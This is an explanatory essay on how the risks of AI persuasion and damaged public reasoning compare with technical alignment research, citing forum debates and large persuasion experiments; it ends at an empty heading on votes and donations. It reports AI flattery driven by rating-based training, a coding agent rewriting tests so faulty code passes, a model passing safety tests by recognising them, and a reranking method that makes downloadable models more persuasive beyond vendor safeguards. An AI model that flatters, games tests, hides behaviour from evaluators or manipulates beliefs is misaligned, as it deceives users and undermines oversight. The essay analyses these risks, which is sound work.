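# How the risks of AI persuasion and damaged public reasoning rank against technical alignment work

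## What is being ranked against what

AI persuasion happens when an AI system changes what people believe, value or do by communicating with them. The system may be a chatbot that talks someone out of a conspiracy theory, a program that mass-produces election propaganda, or a news feed that nobody designed to persuade. Some researchers fear that such influence, along with a wider decline in people's ability to work out what is true, could harm a society so deeply that it never recovers. Many of them also fear that AI systems will pursue goals nobody intended and take control from humans. Technical alignment work is research that aims to prevent this. Since 2020 a small group of writers has argued over whether the danger to public reasoning deserves comparable effort.

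There is no single answer to how the risks of AI persuasion and damaged public reasoning rank against technical alignment work, partly because people disagree about the future and partly because they use the same words for different things. "Alignment" covers several research programmes, one of which includes persuasion. "More important" can mean that a danger is larger, that an extra researcher would do more good there, or that a particular person should work on it. Two people could agree on every fact and still give opposite rankings because one was comparing dangers and the other careers.

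### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is most usefully defined here as changing what someone believes, values or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes that some authors apply the word to the whole range of influence while others use it more narrowly. The broad sense suits a discussion of risk because a model that can argue well can do so for any position. Definitions in AI research also tend to be broad. El-Sayed and colleagues (2024) gathered several, including one that describes AI persuasion as "a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users". Even that definition leaves out most people who read a piece of AI-written propaganda, because they never use the system that wrote it.

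Manipulation influences a person by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning rather than informing it. A companion app manipulates a lonely user if it tells him, whenever he tries to log off, that it will suffer while he is gone. *Lies, Damned Lies* distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion by how open each is. Rational persuasion uses arguments that anyone can inspect, and people who change their minds can say how and why they did. Manipulation covertly exploits weak points in how people decide, and its victims, if they notice, feel played.

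Persuasion can be harmful even when it leads someone to a true conclusion. Suppose a student doubts that 0.999…, with the nines running on forever, equals 1, and an AI tutor takes her through the proof until she agrees. This persuasion is harmless. Now suppose the tutor has learned from thousands of lessons that students give in sooner when they hear that all the bright ones already accept the claim, and it tells her so. She ends up with the same true belief, but the method would have worked just as well for a false one. A test that only checked the accuracy of the tutor's claims would miss this problem.

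The same goes for a feed made up entirely of accurate reports of crimes by one ethnic group, which gives the reader a badly wrong overall picture. El-Sayed and colleagues list deception separately. It is narrower than manipulation in one respect, because the definition they quote requires systematically inducing false beliefs, whereas manipulation can also push people towards true ones.

Flattery also raises the question of whether manipulation requires intent. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on users' ratings, users rate agreement highly, and the chatbot ends up telling a man that his hopeless business plan is brilliant. Nobody set out to mislead him. One of the accounts that El-Sayed and colleagues collect describes AI manipulation through four aspects (incentives, intent, covertness and harm), and the chatbot plainly shows all but intent. Whether it has intent is a hard question, but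 judging the risk doesn't require an answer, because the man's reasoning suffers either way. Under the definition used here, this kind of flattery is manipulation. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of AI-driven persuasion, makes the related point that systems may persuade even when their designers didn't build them to. Flattery is also an alignment failure if the company wanted its product to give honest advice, so the same chatbot can be both a persuasion risk and an alignment problem.

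### Epistemic risk

Epistemic risk is the risk that AI makes people and institutions less able to form accurate beliefs and reason well together. Persuasion is only one of the ways this could happen. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in much the same way and names three mechanisms: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading (handing one's thinking over to a machine), and feedback loops between people and AI systems or among AI systems.

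Feedback loops between AI systems can damage public reasoning even when no one is trying to persuade anyone. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes a case in which one AI system reports the news and others pick up the report and spread it. An error can then seem to be confirmed by several sources that all trace back to the same one. The paper also describes the risk of homogenization, where many people rely on systems that frame problems and weigh evidence in the same way, so no competing approach challenges a mistake in the shared method.

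Offloading is hard to assess because the definition of epistemic risk covers both the accuracy of people's beliefs and their ability to notice when a system goes wrong. If a town council lets a reliable AI system read every planning report on its behalf, its members will hold more accurate beliefs about planning, but they will gradually lose the habit of checking and become less able to notice the system's errors. How much this loss matters depends on how often the system fails and whether anyone else can still catch the failures.

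### Technical alignment work

Technical alignment work is research on making AI systems do what their developers or users intend, and on checking that they do. For example, a researcher might discover that a coding agent told to fix a bug has instead rewritten the test so that the faulty program passes. She would then look for the cause in the agent's training and for a way to detect this behavior in the future.

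If a ministry orders a chatbot to weaken citizens' trust in independent newspapers, and the chatbot does so skilfully and without side effects, it is aligned by the standard of user intent. Alignment work in this sense may therefore succeed completely and still leave much of the persuasion problem unsolved.

Many researchers would not call that chatbot aligned, and the word has long been used in a way that supports them. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three ideals that are all called "alignment" in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*.

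| Ideal | When a system counts as misaligned | The obedient propagandist |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | It falls short of doing what people want it to do | Passes |
| Social judiciousness | Its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create or worsen undesirable social trends | Fails |
| Takeover avoidance | It optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world, with loss of human control as the main fear | Depends on what it is ultimately pursuing |

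Jha and colleagues place worries about highly persuasive language models under social judiciousness. In that sense of "alignment", addressing those worries is part of alignment, so it makes sense to rank them only against the other two ideals. The writers who have tried to rank the problems mostly have takeover avoidance in mind.

The ideals can also conflict, and a grant "for alignment" could go to someone on either side. For example, language models sometimes "hallucinate", or confidently state falsehoods, and someone concerned with misinformation will want to train them not to. Jha and colleagues point out that someone concerned with takeover may object, because the same training makes the models more competent, and competence makes a system with bad goals dangerous.

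### Three things a ranking can mean

Persuasion and epistemic decline are dangers, while technical alignment is an activity. A fair comparison has to rank either two dangers or two activities. The dangers are lasting damage to public reasoning and misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with goals people did not intend gain lasting control over humanity's future. The activities are alignment research and a looser bundle of work on public reasoning, which includes measuring how persuasive models are, drafting rules against manipulative products, and building AI tools that help people find out what is true, such as forecasters and fact-checkers. People in the field call these tools "AI for epistemics".

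**Which danger is larger.** Writers in this debate usually measure a danger's size by how much it adds to the risk of existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This measure gives very little weight to fraud or to one corrupted election, so a reader who cares mainly about harm in the coming decade could accept the same forecasts and still rank the dangers differently.

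Epistemic decline can count as an existential catastrophe in its own right if it ends in lock-in, a state in which nobody can change the prevailing values, beliefs or distribution of power any more. An example would be a regime that has every child's AI tutor and every adult's news assistant teach one doctrine for generations. More modestly, epistemic decline can count as a risk factor, which makes catastrophes more likely without being one itself. For example, a public that trusts no source of information may refuse precautions against an engineered pandemic, which would make the pandemic deadlier.

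*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a survey of the problems that very rapid AI progress could bring, lists AI takeover, value lock-in and epistemic disruption separately among its "grand challenges". This makes the risks easier to track, but the categories can overlap. For example, a misaligned AI might take power by persuading people to hand it over. Anyone adding up the risks then has to choose whether to count this as takeover or epistemic disruption, or count it twice.

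Better data would help less than one might hope. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment for policymakers, finds that harms from AI-generated media now have robust empirical support, while the evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. The documented harms, such as fake videos, are a long way from a society that can never correct its mistakes, and the evidence for dangers that extreme, whether from persuasion or misalignment, is mostly theoretical.

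**Where one more hour or dollar does more good** is a question about marginal value, the good that one more unit of work does given the work already under way. Its answer can differ from the answer to the question about size. For example, a hypothetical town expects to lose 100 houses to floods and 20 to fires over the next ten years. Forty engineers already work on flood defences, and one more would save half a house on average. Nobody works on fire safety, and the first inspector to check chimneys would save four houses. Flooding is five times the larger danger, but the next salary would do eight times as much good if spent on fire safety.

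An extra hire does not always do more good working on the smaller danger. If the townspeople refuse to let a fire inspector in, hiring the first one saves nothing, and flooding is both the larger danger and the better use of the next hire. The comparison concerns only the next person hired, so it doesn't imply that the forty flood engineers should stop work. Funders often break marginal value into importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how far extra work moves the problem) and neglectedness (how little work it already gets), and multiply the three. In the town, flooding scores higher on importance and fire on neglectedness, so the ranking depends on tractability.

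**What one person or funder should do.** Suppose a hydrologist moves to the town. She would save three houses a decade working on flood defences, but only one as a fire inspector. She should work on floods, even though the town should spend its next unrestricted salary on fire prevention. A funder isn't tied to one skill and can pay for both, but must find people able to do the work. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) urges the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, to take up more problems beyond AI safety. He still tells readers to judge for themselves where they would have the most impact. So even if there is a sound case for more work on persuasion, a good alignment researcher may still be right to stay in alignment.

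Two forecasts affect all of these comparisons. Timelines are estimates of when AI will match or exceed human experts across most tasks. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Together they affect how long persuasive but otherwise limited systems could influence a society before far more capable ones arrive, and how much time a project started today has to produce results.

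### How the debate developed

The discussion developed largely on internet forums, and some of its most specific claims are still in comment threads. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo published a post on the forum LessWrong about AI "persuasion tools" and how they might affect collective reasoning, based on work done at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. In 2021 Beth Barnes published a longer analysis, which drew heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas and discussed persuasion alongside more familiar ways alignment could fail.

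Also in 2021, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, and Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on philosophy and AI, debated priorities in the comments of a thread on whether an AI needs to learn human values to be safe. The ambiguity of "rank" came up almost immediately, when Dai asked for a comparison of the value each problem put at risk and Shah preferred to compare what extra effort on each would achieve.

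Lukas Finnveden covered the subject in 2023, in a memo on neglected topics other than alignment for the Meta Coordination Forum, an effective altruism gathering. MacAskill's October 2025 essay, which also began as a memo for that forum, lists "AI persuasion and epistemic disruption" among the areas the movement should take on. The 2026 paper by Yang and colleagues has thirty authors, including alignment researchers such as Stephen Casper and people who run persuasion experiments, such as Thomas Costello and Kobi Hackenburg.

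## How AI influence on beliefs could do lasting harm

To match the scale of a misaligned takeover, harm from AI persuasion has to last or lead to something else that does. By contrast, if AI-written propaganda swings an election, voters can remove the winner a few years later. Writers on AI persuasion describe three routes to lasting harm. An ideology could become so entrenched that nobody can dislodge it. Public reasoning could get worse, so that a society fails to deal with some other danger in time. Or people who keep full control of their AI systems could follow bad advice from them and make choices they can't undo.

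None of these routes requires an AI that can talk anyone into anything. Entrenchment and weaker public reasoning could come from modest influence in each conversation, provided it reaches most people and continues for years. Bad advice could cause harm through superhuman persuasion or through ordinary misplaced trust.

### Ideological lock-in

In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) described six kinds of technology for changing minds. Analysers test messages on different audiences to guide what campaigners produce. Feeders, such as news feeds and search engines, choose what a person sees. Chatbots talk to the target directly, while coaches study a conversation and advise a human persuader on what to say next. One of the two more exotic kinds is drugs that make people suggestible, which fall outside persuasion as defined here because they don't work through communication. The other, which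 he calls the Imperius Curse, is an input that makes its target agree to a request or even switch sides. He expected it to work on AI systems and not on humans, because an attacker can steal a copy of an AI and experiment on it until something works.

Feeders and analysers were already widely used in 2020, but good chatbots were still speculative. Six years later, *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* describes language models as rivals to search engines for questions that need nuance and synthesis.

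In the lock-in argument, ideologies such as religions and political movements compete for human minds much as species compete for territory. Kokotajlo expects believers to use persuasion tools to convert outsiders and strengthen their own faith. Access to the tools will be uneven because large movements have more money and data to build them. The tools also improve with use, so an early lead can grow. He concluded that the world would probably move quickly towards fewer and more powerful ideologies, with fewer breakaway sects. A commenter replied that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave, and Kokotajlo conceded that he had perhaps been wrong to stress the number.

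Barnes's 2021 analysis explains why the ideologies that win out might be bad ones. At present, an ideology's success depends partly on luck and partly on how well its claims fit reality. Children also pick up their parents' beliefs imperfectly. Persuasive AI would help movements keep their members and pass on doctrine more exactly, so success would depend less on truth. Ideologies that press their followers to recruit and indoctrinate would gain the most.

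Small differences in the share of children a movement retains compound over generations. Suppose two movements start at the same size, and their members have just enough children to replace themselves. One keeps two thirds of each new generation. The other gives its children AI tutors that teach its doctrine, and keeps nine tenths. After three generations the first movement has about 30% of its original size and the second about 73%, whichever doctrine is true. The tutors don't need superhuman abilities to do this if they teach well and have a captive audience.

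Barnes describes two possible end states. One is stable authoritarianism, in which a government uses persuasive AI on its own population. In the other, society splits into closed camps. Parents who fear manipulation by a rival's AI let their children see only material that fits the family's beliefs, and the camps gradually lose the ability to reason or cooperate with one another.

Barnes herself gives a reason to doubt that people are easy to persuade. Humans evolved among others who wanted to exploit them, so a short exchange with an untrusted stranger shouldn't easily change how someone acts on important matters. She also found no clear examples of cheap, scalable ways to influence people. But friends and partners probably shape people's views far more than advertisements do, and until now nobody could produce companions at scale. Her test for "moderately competent persuasion" is a companion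 bot that, after some months, has an even chance of forming an emotional bond with its user. It would then influence the user's opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner would, and whoever ran the bot could choose the opinions. This answers the evolutionary objection because the user no longer treats the bot as a stranger, but the argument then depends on people spending a lot of time with such systems.

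One commenter on Kokotajlo's post doubted that new tools would change which ideas win. The commenter argued that people have long competed to spread their values, so the most attractive values, meaning those that people readily adopt and pass on, should already be common. The values that do best under a new technology will therefore probably resemble those that did best under the old one. The commenter added that nobody could use persuasion to turn humanity to an arbitrary goal such as making paperclips, a stock example in AI safety, because ordinary human values would easily outcompete it.

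The same commenter argued that the worry applies to anything that changes how people deliberate, including better education, because any such change affects which values prevail. If it is alarming that AI makes people more persuasive, perhaps it should also be alarming that schools teach them to argue well. But the commenter accepted that AI might bring an unusually sharp change, which would justify unusual caution.

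Kokotajlo agreed about the paperclips and that his argument was fundamentally about competition between ideas, not about AI. He disagreed about speed, arguing that although ideas adapt to new conditions much faster than species do, technology may soon change faster still, and then the ideas that succeeded in the past would be a poor guide to which ones will succeed next. He thought education was a poor comparison because it had not recently made groups much more rational. He also saw no reason to expect attractive values to be good ones, even in a stable environment.

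That last reply matters most. For the reasons the commenter gives, persuasion tools are unlikely to fill the world with bizarre values, but familiar values can be terrible. Religious wars and totalitarian movements won mass support with only human persuaders.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the harm would be permanent. Values have always drifted, so a bad shift in this century might be reversed in the next. The commenter thought the drift would probably stop once enough people deliberately set out to steer the future, but that this might take long enough for earlier changes to fade first. On this view, bad persuasion does permanent damage only if it comes shortly before values stop changing or helps to stop the change.

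Cheap censorship could help to stop them. Another commenter, responding to Barnes, imagined AI cutting the cost of censorship a hundredfold, so that one censor with AI assistants could do the work of hundreds, while propaganda became twice as effective. This scenario doesn't require a charming chatbot. There is a small precedent from 2017, when two chatbots in China, Microsoft's XiaoBing and Turing Robot's BabyQ, went offline to be changed so that they would stop criticizing the Communist Party.

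But it is much easier to silence a chatbot than to make it convert people. In one of Barnes's optimistic scenarios, officials overdo it with an AI celebrity who praises the party, the public laughs, and companies only add filters. The closed camps seem even further off. Barnes cites 2016 figures in which about 25% of people in Britain would be unhappy if their child married a supporter of the opposing party, and about 40% in the United States would be upset. That hostility is real, but a society in which most parents would accept such a marriage is not close to splitting into sealed communities. Lock-in is more plausible in a state that already controls schools, media and the police, where AI persuasion would add to its existing powers.

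### Slower responses to other dangers

Kokotajlo expected persuasion tools to improve gradually, along with defences against them, and collective reasoning to get somewhat worse overall. He did not expect AI to drive the world insane. He thought even a small decline was serious because it would make society worse at noticing and solving its problems in general. This could increase dangers such as world war, revolution and terrorism, as well as failures to manage AI itself.

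Suppose a company reports that its newest model behaved well in safety tests only because it recognised them as tests, and a government has weeks to decide whether to stop the release. If half the legislature believes that a rival company invented the report, and each side's AI assistants supply good arguments for what that side already believes, the decision may come too late. This could happen without anyone holding fanatical beliefs, and with AI no more persuasive than a competent lobbyist.

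Kokotajlo noted that a decline in reasoning would be almost as bad if it affected only the researchers and officials who work on AI risk, or the people they need to convince, as if it were general. He also argued that the date that matters is when it becomes too late to reduce the risk, which could be well before any AI takes over. Worse reasoning brings that date forward even if AI progress doesn't speed up.

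This route requires the least from the technology, and the harm to public reasoning doesn't have to be permanent. A few bad years are enough if they coincide with a decision that has permanent effects. But the route does require that AI make reasoning worse on balance, and that the relevant decisions depend on the kind of reasoning that suffers. A small group of well-informed officials might handle an emergency competently while public debate was in a terrible state, though they would still need the public to comply with their decisions.

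Yang and colleagues give the fullest account of how reasoning could get worse. They argue that three mechanisms (persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading, and feedback loops) probably amplify one another. For example, a popular assistant might learn to agree with users who distrust a new vaccine. Users who rely on AI instead of checking medical claims themselves would accept what it tells them and repeat it online. Other AI systems would then find those posts and report that many people have doubts. This feedback loop would make the claim look like common knowledge and the next user easier to persuade.

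Yang and colleagues expect such loops to narrow the range of ideas that people and AI systems draw on. They think this narrowing already makes thinking more uniform and may later fragment it. Both could happen at once if people within each group came to think more alike while the groups grew further apart in their views. There is plenty of AI-written text to feed these loops. *Architecting Trust* cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of published US news articles.

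Researchers have begun to collect direct evidence that one of these mechanisms, offloading, harms thinking. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a study by Gerlich, who found that people who used AI tools more often did worse on critical thinking, and that offloading statistically accounted for the link. But Gerlich surveyed people only once and relied on their own reports of how much they used AI. People who were already weaker at critical thinking may have used it more.

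Randomised trials avoid that problem because they assign help at random. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a series of them, in which AI help made people less persistent and worse at working alone. The paper presents this as evidence for "gradual disempowerment", the hypothesis that humans will lose influence step by step as AI takes over their roles. The trials establish cause and effect for individuals, but they are weak evidence that a parliament would become unable to scrutinise a budget, because institutions have rules, records and opponents that can make up for the weaknesses of any one member.

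People have also handed mental work to tools before. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, notes that relying on objects for memory and calculation often led people to reorganise and specialise their mental work, with no general decline. An accountant who stops adding columns by hand can spend the time checking whether the figures make sense. Generative AI can do that checking too. It can weigh evidence, compare alternatives and recommend an action, so it can take over the judgement a person would need to catch its mistakes. Yang and colleagues also argue that offloading to AI differs in kind from offloading to earlier technologies. This is a good reason to expect a different outcome, but it remains a prediction until researchers follow users for years.

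Earlier alarms are also a reason for some scepticism. Barnes thought that most past fears of epistemic decline had turned out wrong, such as the fear that social media increases polarisation, which she thought it probably didn't. She concluded that anyone raising a new alarm should meet a somewhat higher standard of evidence. Kokotajlo had the opposite impression of the same period. He wrote that collective reasoning seemed to have deteriorated over the previous decade, even though the internet had brought search engines and Wikipedia. Neither view is based on an agreed measure of how well a society reasons, so it is hard to tell who is right.

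### Whether AI will make reasoning worse on balance

AI systems that can mislead people can also check facts for them, and several writers expect the good effects to outweigh the bad. The main statement of this view is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, in which Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider what would happen if AI compressed a century of scientific, social and political change into about a decade. The dangers they list include super-persuasion, viral ideologies, stubborn resistance to valid arguments, and failure to take in discoveries as unsettling as learning that the Earth goes round the Sun. They still judge that AI's effect on reasoning will "likely be positive overall".

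They think AI can help in three ways. It can check facts and arguments at a scale no newspaper could afford. It can make forecasts, and if its forecasts on ordinary questions keep coming true, people will come to trust it on controversial ones too. It can also give people something like wise advice on hard decisions. They also expect the market to help, because users will prefer honest models to dishonest ones.

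*Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse*, a blog post written in response, argues against each of these hopes. Fact-checking works when people agree on what counts as evidence, and very rapid change might destroy that agreement. Forecasters need time to build a record, and they wouldn't have it. People who feel their beliefs are under attack may not want wise advice, and may be unable to tell it from manipulation. As for the market, social media users often choose what confirms their views over what challenges them, and today's chatbots already flatter their users. The post predicts "epistemic collapse", a breakdown in how humanity decides what is true.

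Its author has since qualified the argument heavily, putting 70% on some form of epistemic collapse if an intelligence explosion happens, but only 30% on the specific claims in the post. In March 2026 the author added that society could probably avoid collapse if it adopted a set of proposed AI tools for collective reasoning, but called this "a big if". The percentages are personal judgements not based on a model, so they show little more than how worried one informed writer is.

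Moorhouse replied in the post's comments that philosophers already disagree about consciousness and causation, and that this makes no difference to someone trying to understand US politics. He couldn't see why people would ignore a forecaster with a perfect record, or why they couldn't inspect a source's reasoning and warn others if it was bad. He also observed that many people already hold wild beliefs without disaster. Someone can live comfortably while wrong about the age of the Earth, but people tend to be right about things where a mistake would soon hurt them, such as which side of the road to drive on.

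This argument is persuasive for private choices but much less so for public ones, where most of the dangers in this debate lie. A single voter who is wrong about pandemic policy suffers almost no harm from the mistake, because one vote rarely changes the result, but everyone suffers if millions make the same mistake. The post's author instead replied that people with AI-enhanced minds might build systems that nobody else could use, and that conspiracy theorists might turn large groups against even an excellent forecaster. The distrust of official advice during the COVID-19 pandemic makes the second worry easy to believe.

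Much therefore depends on whether people want help with reasoning. *AI for epistemics*, an essay on how AI could change the way people decide what to believe, suggests that most of the task may be motivating more people to try to see things accurately more of the time. It also argues that feedback loops could easily amplify AI's effects. A public that values accuracy will buy accurate tools and get better at recognising them, but the same process will make a public that wants reassurance worse at noticing flattery from the tools it buys.

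Even if the optimists are right about the overall effect, the danger could still be serious. Suppose there is an 85% chance that AI makes public reasoning much better and a 15% chance that it makes it much worse at a critical moment. The expected effect may well be positive, but the 15% chance would still be worth reducing if doing so took little effort.

### Bad permanent choices without a takeover

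Barnes suspected that her analysis had spent too long on whether dangerous persuasion would arrive before misaligned AI. She thought the bigger risk might come in a world where "we solve 'alignment' according to a narrow definition" but persuasion still damages the process by which people work out what they value, which writers in the field call reflection. Examples range from a teenager deciding whether to keep her parents' religion to a civilisation deciding what rights to give new kinds of minds or how to divide the resources of space.

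Imagine that no AI wants power, and a constitutional convention asks its AI advisers how to share out resources beyond Earth. The advisers try to help, as their users intend. But their developers trained them on ratings from people who couldn't tell a correct answer from a convincing one, so the advisers have become very good at giving convincing answers. They propose a terrible plan, which the delegates discuss at length, find compelling and adopt in a form that later generations can't amend. Everybody involved believes they chose it freely.

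The crucial premise is that training favours persuasive answers over correct ones. Barnes explains that it might because a company can find out whether an answer persuades by asking the people who read it, while finding out whether it is correct requires expert checking, which costs more and is harder to scale. One reader of her analysis added that the gap is widest in philosophy, where people don't even agree on what makes an answer correct. No procedure exists for checking a claim about what future generations are owed in the way a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line.

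In an exchange with Wei Dai, Rohin Shah hoped that AI would be able to tell which philosophy someone had optimised for persuasion. Dai asked how anyone would train it to do so. Shah's hope has some basis, since a system that understands how rhetoric works could flag suspicious appeals to vanity or fear. But spotting tricks doesn't settle whether a conclusion is true, since an argument without them can still be wrong. Dai's question remains hard for the decisions that matter here, where a mistake won't become apparent until it is too late.

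Tools meant to improve reasoning could cause the same problem. Forethought, a research organisation, supports building such tools quickly, but its *AI for AI for Epistemics* names two main risks. One is that powerful tools steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing. The other is "trust lock-in": many people come to rely on a tool that doesn't deserve it, and the tool keeps recommending itself. Someone who asks an assistant whether to keep trusting it has no independent check on the answer.

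Moorhouse's reply to the collapse post also applies here. Almost everyone accepts that the Earth goes round the Sun without repeating the observations, because they trust the people who made them, so deference alone can't be the problem. That trust is well supported because astronomers could check each other's work and win fame by overturning it. If most people took their moral and political views from a few AI systems, and those systems also wrote most of the criticism, people's trust in them would have much less support.

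Whether AI influence does lasting harm also depends on how people defer to it. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) distinguishes handing over the work of thinking from handing over the belief itself. A man who wonders whether to stop eating meat might have an AI gather the evidence and the best arguments on each side, then make up his own mind. Or he might ask for the answer and adopt it. Then he may be unable to say why he believes it, and he is less likely to revise it when conditions change. The paper also warns that people can do this unintentionally, particularly when a system's design removes every point at which they would stop and question it.

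The damage is permanent only if people also act on their beliefs in ways they can't take back. *A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in* describes how this could happen. People gather around different AI reasoning systems and defer to them more and more. When transformative AI arrives, those who already have resources gain more, and each group lets its system manage them. The systems then trade with one another, and each determines how its group's resources are used. The sketch assumes that this cycle of deference is very stable, which is open to doubt. A group whose system gave bad advice on investments or medicine would notice and might switch. But it would have no such warning about bad advice on values, so a system could earn trust on testable questions and then mislead the group on questions that can't be tested.

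The route described so far doesn't require AI to be more persuasive than a respected expert, but a stronger version does. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a peer-reviewed philosophy paper, argues that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes, and that the difficulties of training make it plausible that such systems won't be reliably truthful. If both claims are true, people could no longer learn from arguments in the usual way. People normally treat finding a case convincing, after careful thought, as some evidence that it is right. If an AI could make an equally convincing case for the opposite conclusion, being convinced would be almost no evidence that the case was right.

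Dai described a similar future in a remark that Kokotajlo quotes at the start of his post. In that future, anyone could enter a conclusion and an audience and receive the most convincing arguments for that audience. Joining a discussion would then mean risking one's values. Another forum user asked whether most people already ignore clever arguments and judge instead whether the speaker seems to be on their side. That habit offers some protection against manipulation, even by a very capable AI. But people who adopted it would also reject sound arguments from anyone outside their group, including warnings that they were about to make a permanent mistake.

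## How persuasive AI systems are, as measured

Barnes's 2021 analysis set two thresholds for AI persuasion that are concrete enough to compare with experiments. In the test for "highly competent" persuasion, a stranger talks to a charismatic AI avatar for as long as they like, knowing that it may lie and can show them fake videos and sources. The system passes if there is an even chance that the stranger then trusts it more than other sources of information and would keep choosing it over them for the next few days.

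"Moderately competent" persuasion works through familiarity. One example is a companion bot with as much influence as an opinionated partner. Another is an assistant that gives a user good advice on matters he can check, such as which train to catch. The assistant counts as moderately competent if there is an even chance that he comes to trust it more than his friends on matters he can't check and lets it choose and summarise his news.

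Most experiments measure only how far a single conversation of about ten minutes moves a paid participant's opinion on a political issue. They are useful evidence about persuasion by an AI system the participant has no history with, but they provide little evidence about companions and assistants that people use regularly.

### What a single conversation does

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports the largest set of experiments. In these, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

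A ten-point effect on this scale is an average shift, not the share of participants who changed sides. Everyone might have moved from 40 to 50, or one in five might have moved from 20 to 70 while the rest stayed where they were.

The average effect across the conditions was 9.4 points, from conversations of about nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have an effect of 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

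Tailoring arguments to each person added less than half a point here, although a common worry about AI propaganda is that systems will use what they know about people to persuade them. Model size mattered more, since a tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Later training had a larger effect still, with a 3.5-point difference between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in that training.

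Of eight instructions given to the AI, telling it to give people facts and evidence worked best. This produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to reframe the argument in terms of the listener's moral values worked less well than that.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one in the United States, and it found no clear gain from interaction. In the much larger British experiments, though, talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message that a model had written.

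Persuasive systems may also be cheap to build. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which reply would shift an opinion most, then had it choose among at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This increased the opinion shift produced by a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, matching one version of GPT-4o. Safeguards that large companies build into their products would not stop someone who used this method.

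### AI against human persuaders

Until recently, chatbots were about as persuasive as ordinary campaign material. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments with 10,417 people. In one, participants either talked with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or watched a three-minute video of a teacher. Both argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, and each raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points. The other experiment compared a newer Claude model with 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on three issues, and again the chatbot was no more persuasive.

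The next models were more persuasive than the videos they were compared with. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven of them on 19,145 people. On the same tuition question, four chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. They also had a larger effect than an advertisement against raising the minimum wage, at 13.6 points compared with 5.9. The second comparison is weaker because a technical fault blanked out the video, so the researchers used an adjusted figure from their earlier study instead.

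Better reasoning may not explain the whole improvement. The newer chatbots also had different instructions and wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, more than twice as many as the older ones.

Campaign videos are also easy to beat, since they can't respond to the viewer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people in live text conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, supported the work. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was a human or a machine. Three measured opinions on British policy issues.

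| Persuader | Experience and preparation | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each; issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Four elimination rounds | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research on issues they had chosen | 8.3 |
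| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool built around the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI models | An instruction to argue with information | About 13 |

The best human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A coaching tool showed debaters how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point in them. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders in the first two experiments was higher than the AI average.

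Speed and length help to explain the AI's lead over the coached debaters. The debaters typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length in a further test, its lead vanished and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

The AI's advantage in these trials probably came from the amount of material it could present, not from rhetorical skill that humans lack. This falls short of the superhuman persuasion that many people fear, in which a few well-chosen sentences overwhelm a listener. But the AI's speed is still an advantage, and humans won't match it through practice.

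The setting favoured the AI to some extent. Everyone communicated by typing, and the researchers disabled pasting so that nobody could pass off AI text as their own. Professionals might have done better if they could have pasted in prepared answers. More importantly, everyone was talking to a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders people already know and trust, such as a friend or a family doctor.

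### Votes, petitions and donations

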